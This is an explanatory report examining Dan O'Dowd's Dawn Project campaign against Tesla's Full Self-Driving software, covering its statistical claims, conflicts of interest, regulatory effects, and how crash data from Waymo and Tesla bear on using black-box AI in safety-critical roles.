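O'Dowd claimed that if every car used FSD, millions of people would die every day. A rough calculation can produce such a number. If a billion cars each drove for 48 minutes a day, the American average that the project used, and hit something every 36 minutes, there would be about 1.3 billion collisions a day. At the US rate of roughly one road death for every 190 reported crashes, about seven million people would die. That toll could not recur daily, however, because most of the cars would be wrecked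 on the first day.

The calculation only works if no driver ever intervenes. But the project defined a likely collision as one that would have happened without the driver, and in the videos a driver did step in. The same problem affects its claim that FSD's collision rate was 8,506 times the human accident rate, which compares crashes that drivers prevented with crashes that happened. A fairer test would compare a person supervising FSD with a person driving alone. Templeton noted in 2022 that more than 50,000 people were using FSD and that he knew of no serious accidents, only a handful of very minor ones. He called the claim "pure hyperbole", since nobody would release such a system to drive unsupervised or trust it with their lives.

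But supervision can fail. Templeton thought the risk could grow as the software improved, because a driver who intervenes once a day, rather than every few minutes, may stop paying attention. Lambert (2026), in *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, reports that Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi questioned the Department of Transportation in September 2026 after NBC found 43 videos of drivers asleep in Teslas. Those videos have the same limits as O'Dowd's, since they prove that some drivers fall asleep but can't show how many.

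### Was Tesla a fair target?

Templeton considered Tesla "an odd target" because insecure infrastructure was already in use and would do more damage in a war. O'Dowd largely agrees. He told Vice that infrastructure was "the bigger issue" and that self-driving cars were "just the most egregious one right now". He therefore defends the choice on tactical grounds, since a car running a stop sign is more compelling on television than a vulnerable water plant.

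Chris Clark, another critic, said that someone could make a similar video about almost any developer of self-driving technology. He's right that a compilation of one company's mistakes can't show that it is worse than another company. O'Dowd claimed that Waymo and others were far ahead, but his project graded only Tesla, so its analysis can't support the comparison.

Other critics said O'Dowd's business gave him a conflict of interest. Green Hills supplied software for BMW's iX, a rival to Tesla's Model X, and Tesla North also listed Toyota, Ford, Jaguar and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, as Green Hills customers. When CNBC pressed him, O'Dowd said "we're a competitor in a moderate way", because Green Hills sells tools to the people who write self-driving software but doesn't write any itself. He told Vice that the accusation was "a sham" and that his accusers, who owned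 Tesla shares, had the real conflict of interest. He has also argued that competitors know a product best.

That last answer has some merit, since a company that sells debugging tools to carmakers should be good at recognising bad software. But a competitor also has a reason to look only for faults, and O'Dowd's own organisation chose and graded the videos. The recorded errors are still real, but his commercial interest makes independent tests such as AMCI's more valuable, and he should have told viewers about it. The project's 2023 Super Bowl advertisement apparently didn't mention it, according to MediaPost.

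Journalists disagree about whether the Dawn Project is a non-profit. Vice called it one, as did CarPro's *Would You Trust Tesla's Self-Driving System* (2023). Templeton, who had talked to O'Dowd at length, wrote that it was not a non-profit, that it would charge for services, and that Green Hills might gain business from it. In *Cease and Desist* (2022), a letter demanding that O'Dowd withdraw his claims about FSD, Tesla addressed "The Dawn Project, Inc.", but American non-profits are often corporations too, so the name doesn't settle the matter. Templeton's account is more specific and probably more reliable. He also concluded that the campaign was not a scheme to make money, because there are better ways to do that.

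### What the campaign achieved

The campaign got attention. Bangor Daily News (2022) reported that O'Dowd's Senate campaign spent $2 million on advertisements in markets across 36 states, including Maine, where nobody could vote for him. He told Vice that he hoped to win enough votes to bargain with other politicians, who could gain his supporters by adopting his position. That part of the plan failed because he won too few votes. Tesla's lawyers put his share at "barely 1%".

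In February 2023 he paid $600,000 for a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that showed a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins. It ran in selected markets, including Washington and several state capitals. According to Autoblog (2023), Elon Musk replied that the advertisement would make more people aware that a Tesla could drive itself under supervision. Musk may have had a point, since such attention can also sell the product. The campaign also lost some credibility because of its methods. After another Super Bowl advertisement a year later, the NTSB (2024), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, said that the project had used the agency's seal without permission and that the agency did not endorse the project's work.

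Four days after the 2023 advertisement, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, announced a recall of more than 360,000 Teslas with FSD. It had found that the software could behave unsafely around intersections. Tesla disputed the findings but agreed to fix the problem with a remote software update. In *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* (Hetzner, 2023), O'Dowd says that Tesla had finally acknowledged the flaws his tests had found and that "to that extent, we have achieved our goal". He called the remedy "woefully inadequate".

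The advertisement is unlikely to have caused the recall. NHTSA had been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance technology since August 2021, before O'Dowd had heard of FSD. It expanded the investigation in June 2022, and in January 2023 its acting head said that the work was moving fast, according to Fortune (2023). Other people were also pressing for action. Two senators questioned Tesla in February 2022 about cars rolling through stop signs (Laing, 2022), and Nader called for a recall that August. A year of advertisements may have added to the pressure on NHTSA, but nothing in the record shows that it changed the outcome. The findings were also milder than O'Dowd's claims. Hetzner noted that NHTSA described "specific and rare circumstances", whereas O'Dowd had said that FSD would "indiscriminately mow down" children.

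The campaign has had more direct success in getting a hearing from lawmakers. The Dawn Project (2026) reported that it had briefed several congressional committees in 2025 and 2026 and testified before a committee of the California Senate. It then asked for three things:

- an end to the rule that exempts FSD from most reporting and liability requirements for autonomous vehicles because a human supervises it
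- a public register of where, and in what conditions, self-driving software may operate
- immediate reporting of crashes

These three measures are narrower than what O'Dowd wanted in 2022, when he told Vice that self-driving software should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft. A carmaker could comply with all three without changing how it writes software. Even so, they face a difficult political climate. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that regulators were pursuing a "deregulatory agenda" while Congress still had no settled framework for autonomous vehicles.

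More than four years after O'Dowd called FSD the "first danger", his campaign had not moved on to a second. None of its three demands concerns infrastructure, and the project didn't claim credit for any rule on infrastructure software. The former congressman Peter DeFazio registered to lobby for it on self-driving Teslas, the only issue listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Dawn Project*. Of the ten most recent announcements in GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*, running up to April 2026, nine were about Tesla and one attacked "snake oil" AI. The recent support for stricter oversight of American water utilities came after hackers attacked them, and there's no sign that the Tesla campaign played a part.

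## What does self-driving show about using AI where lives depend on it?

Much of O'Dowd's complaint about FSD was that Tesla tested it carelessly, which a more patient company could fix. His broader objection, to black-box AI, would apply even to a company that tested for decades. Self-driving cars offer a good way to check that objection because they have now driven hundreds of millions of miles with no one at the wheel.

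### Why O'Dowd rejects black-box AI

Templeton described O'Dowd's reasoning in 2022. When a neural network makes a mistake, its engineers add training data until the mistake stops. They can't read the network to confirm that they have fixed the cause, so the error may come back in a slightly different situation. O'Dowd accepts that testing can make such a system more reliable, but he thinks it can never prove the system reliable. He wants to bar opaque machine learning from critical uses altogether.

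O'Dowd would instead build self-driving cars from conventional algorithms and have them exchange messages with each other and with sensors along the road. A car that receives a message about a red light doesn't need to recognise the light through a camera. Templeton pointed out that developers had largely abandoned this idea. The equipment is of little use until most other cars and roads have it, and every wireless link gives hackers another way in, although O'Dowd believes his methods would secure the links. About one insurance claim in six comes from hitting a deer, which sends no messages, so a car has to see well on its own, and once it can, the messages add little.

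Conventional software is worst at interpreting images, which is a problem for O'Dowd. A programmer can write an exact rule for when a valve should close, but nobody has managed to write one that reliably picks out a child in a camera image. Proving software correct, as has been done for a small kernel, requires an exact description of correct behaviour, and this task doesn't have one. Templeton rarely met a developer who planned to do without machine learning. Some developers want an "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into steering commands. Others use networks for particular jobs, such as spotting obstacles, and connect them with ordinary code.

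### The "snake oil" adverts

In 2024 the Dawn Project extended its argument from Tesla to the whole AI industry in full-page adverts in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. Argophilia reported that they asked whether AI was "The Magnificent Scam by the Magnificent Seven", meaning Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. According to Computer Weekly's *Dawn Project calls out Big Tech for selling AI snake oil*, the campaign warned against using AI in weapons, heavy machinery and infrastructure. Part of its evidence was that ChatGPT, when asked for the US states ending in Y, gave five answers, of which only Kentucky and New Jersey were correct. O'Dowd said researchers accept that "hallucinations", the false statements language models produce, are a "fundamental and unsolvable weakness".

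*The ‘Magnificent Seven’ are Pouring Billions into Useless AI*, an International Policy Digest article from that year with much the same wording, called AI "useless for anything beyond trivialities". It noted that the terms of use for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama forbid various critical uses, and took this as an admission that the products don't work.

The claim that AI is good only for trivialities is plainly wrong in late 2026, when models can write machine-checked proofs and solve the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise. A company may sensibly stop customers from putting a general-purpose chatbot in charge of a nuclear plant, but its terms of use are weak evidence of what a purpose-built system can do. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used Gemini to train part of the software that drives its cars.

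The claim about reliability has held up better. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't hit refresh when that happens. Calling the problem "unsolvable" goes beyond the evidence, but a model can be very good at hard problems and still fail unpredictably at easy ones, which is a serious defect in a power station.

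The campaign also said that AI in such roles must "never fail in any safety critical incident". That is a strange standard for cars, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and a system that sometimes fails could still save most of those people.

### The safer car or the explainable one?

Templeton likes to ask people to choose between a system whose workings engineers can explain and one they can't explain but that is twice as safe in testing. The people he asks often choose the explainable one, and O'Dowd is among them.

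The case for the opaque system is that it may be safer. If the explainable cars would kill 100 people a year and the opaque ones 50, choosing the explainable cars would mean 50 more deaths a year. People already get into taxis without being able to inspect the driver's brain. They rely on a driving test and the driver's record, which are both forms of testing.

O'Dowd's answer is stronger than this suggests, because the second system is only known to be twice as good *in testing*. The tests may have left out the conditions in which it fails. With readable code, engineers can trace a failure to a faulty rule and work out where else that rule applies. Hackers can also search for inputs that fool a network, and engineers can't tell from a good record in ordinary traffic how the network would handle them. A rare fault that affected every car on the same day could outweigh the benefit of years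 of lower crash rates.

The choice therefore depends on how well the tests represent real use. If they represent it well, O'Dowd's preference gets people killed. If they don't, his caution is reasonable, and someone has to work out how much testing would be enough.

### What can test-driving establish?

Suppose a fleet of cars has a probability *r* of killing someone in any mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would produce *n* miles without a death less than 5% of the time. That happens when *rn* exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate per mile is about 3/*n*.

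*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The table gives two of the report's results and three others from the same kind of calculation.

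| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human drivers' (no injuries so far) | 3.9 million |
| Death rate no worse than human drivers' (no deaths so far) | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| Death rate no more than half of human drivers' (no deaths so far) | 550 million |
| Death rate measured to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion |

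Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before a company puts its cars on sale. O'Dowd was right on this point. But driving can provide good evidence about injuries fairly quickly, because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths.

The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo replaces each version of its software much sooner than that. If it counts miles driven by older versions, it is assuming that the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous.

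A software update apparently introduced a fault after Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company had to recall the software it had released from August 20 until the November 5 release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars stopping for a school bus and then setting off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. At two million miles a week, the faulty software covered roughly 22 million miles before the new release. Even with no deaths in that distance, the formula could only rule out death rates more than twelve times the human rate.

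Mileage is also a poor guide to safety in rare conditions, since a fleet may drive a very long way without meeting them. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. While it worked on a permanent fix, the company changed its maps and put tighter weather limits on where the cars could go. Hacking is even harder to assess from mileage, since no number of uneventful miles rules out a single break-in that affects every car at once.

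### Waymo's record

Waymo's evidence on injuries is strong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, summarises two comparisons with human drivers, one by Kusano and colleagues in 2024 and a longer one in 2025. Waymo reported that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted the longer study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises another study, which used insurance claims. The newest figures are Waymo's own, from September 2026.

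| Evidence | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports (2024) | 7.1 million | 80% lower for injury crashes, 55% lower for police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims (2024) | 25.3 million | 92% lower for injury claims, 88% lower for property damage |
| Crash reports (2025) | 56.7 million | 92% lower for crashes injuring pedestrians, 96% lower for injury crashes at intersections |
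| Company update (2026) | 270 million | 82% lower for injury crashes, 95% lower for serious injuries or worse |

Waymo says it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The difference is too large to be luck, so any doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

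Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, and its staff did much of the research. However, it has to report crashes to federal authorities, and the insurance study relied on claims. That study also partly answers the objection that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones, because its injury claims were still 90% lower than those for recent models with modern driver aids. The more lasting limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results can't show how they would do on an icy mountain road.

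There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. City streets also have a different death rate from the national one. Waymo probably prevents deaths too, given the large drop in serious injuries, but nobody can yet measure how many.

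Waymo's cars still make mistakes for which a human driver would lose their licence. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school-bus violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had fixed every car. The agency was already investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica that January. The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin violations.

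### Tesla's record

Nobody outside Tesla can make a comparable estimate for FSD. American carmakers must report any crash that hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 for July 2026, the most in any month so far, including four crashes that killed seven people.

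These are counts, and calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. Lambert accepts that Tesla drivers probably cover more assisted miles than anyone else's, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share mainly to the size of its fleet. The Dawn Project makes the same mistake when it cites 60 deaths and 3,384 accidents without the miles driven. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect 60 deaths in about 5.5 billion miles. Whether Tesla's figure is good or bad depends on how many miles its cars drove with the systems on, and on which roads. A crash report also doesn't establish that the software caused the crash.

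Tesla could help by publishing more crash data. According to Lambert, it blacks out the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the car was on a road the system was approved for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether FSD is improving.

Even with the mileage, comparing FSD with Waymo would mislead, because FSD's crash record reflects both the software and a supervising driver, while Waymo's cars operate without a driver. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, should eventually allow a fairer comparison. But Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin only on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them.

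In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the Model Y was the first vehicle to pass its new driver-assistance benchmark. The result covers 2026 cars built on or after November 12, 2025, which passed eight tests, including automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping and blind-spot intervention. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* pointed out that these are basic features. None of the tests covers traffic lights or school buses, so the benchmark is evidence about Tesla's safety aids and not about FSD.

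The regulator's concerns about FSD are separate. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports a toll of 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These counts justify an investigation, but again they aren't rates.

### What O'Dowd now says about Waymo

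In TechFinitive's 2026 interview *Meet Dan O’Dowd, Elon Musk’s least favourite billionaire*, O'Dowd said that Waymo's cars "aren't perfect" but that, according to independent analysis, they were cutting accidents by 80%. "So they are in fact safer than a human driver," he said. He credited the cars' many sensors, careful design and long testing with professional drivers.

The figure is a little generous. The 2024 comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. If that was O'Dowd's source, "independent" isn't quite right either, because Kusano works for Waymo. But O'Dowd's conclusion is well supported. Surprisingly, he based it on crash statistics for a system that runs on neural networks.

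Waymo relies heavily on neural networks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A second, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. Engineers train large versions of these networks, then use them to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

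Waymo says its driving system isn't a black box. Its networks also produce a readable list of objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that "you can't build trust with a black box" and criticises pure end-to-end systems, the approach Tesla is betting on. Axios noted that stricter standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

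These features let engineers see whether a car failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist and made a bad decision. But they don't show why a network selected one path over another, and Waymo calls the checking layer itself "AI-based". By the standard O'Dowd gave Templeton, Waymo's software shouldn't be on the road.

O'Dowd could reconcile the two positions by saying that "safer than a human driver" is a lower standard than "never fails", and that statistics can establish only the lower one, but he would then have to give up the ban. If Waymo prevents four in five injury crashes, barring its software until someone writes an explainable replacement would lead to many more injuries. His 2026 answer is better than his 2022 one, whether he changed his mind or didn't think about Waymo's networks when he praised its sensors.

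### Is there now a working standard?

O'Dowd trusts Waymo because of its staged testing, professional test drivers and redundant sensors. These reasons amount to a standard, and they describe the leading company's practice fairly well. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist at the wheel, then carries employees with no one at the wheel, and then admits the public. In Houston it opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. Tesla, by contrast, released FSD to ordinary customers. Still, Waymo's approach is one company's practice, and American law doesn't require all of it.

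The standard isn't sufficient either, because Waymo's school-bus fault got past every part of it. More sensors probably wouldn't have helped, since the cars stopped for the buses and then wrongly drove on. Reports from outside the company and a regulator with the power to demand answers exposed the problem, so any serious standard needs those as well. The immediate crash reporting that O'Dowd recently requested would help. Waymo's fault is also awkward for his campaign, which has long used passing a stopped school bus as evidence against Tesla.

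The approach also will not transfer easily to the infrastructure that O'Dowd cares about most. Driving safety is unusually easy to measure because minor crashes are common, each one usually harms few people, and human performance is well documented. A disastrous grid failure might happen once in decades. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing that an AI controller causes fewer than one disaster a century would take 300 years of operation without one. A hundred power stations could accumulate those 300 years of operation in three years, but if they all ran the same software, a single attack might bring them all down. O'Dowd's objection to black-box AI is therefore stronger for power grids than for the cars he started with.

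Utilities could still use AI without trusting it completely. A water plant might let a neural network suggest how much chlorine to add while a small conventional program blocks any dose outside safe limits. A maximum dose is easy to specify exactly, unlike the appearance of a child in the road, and O'Dowd's expensive methods are well suited to a program that small.
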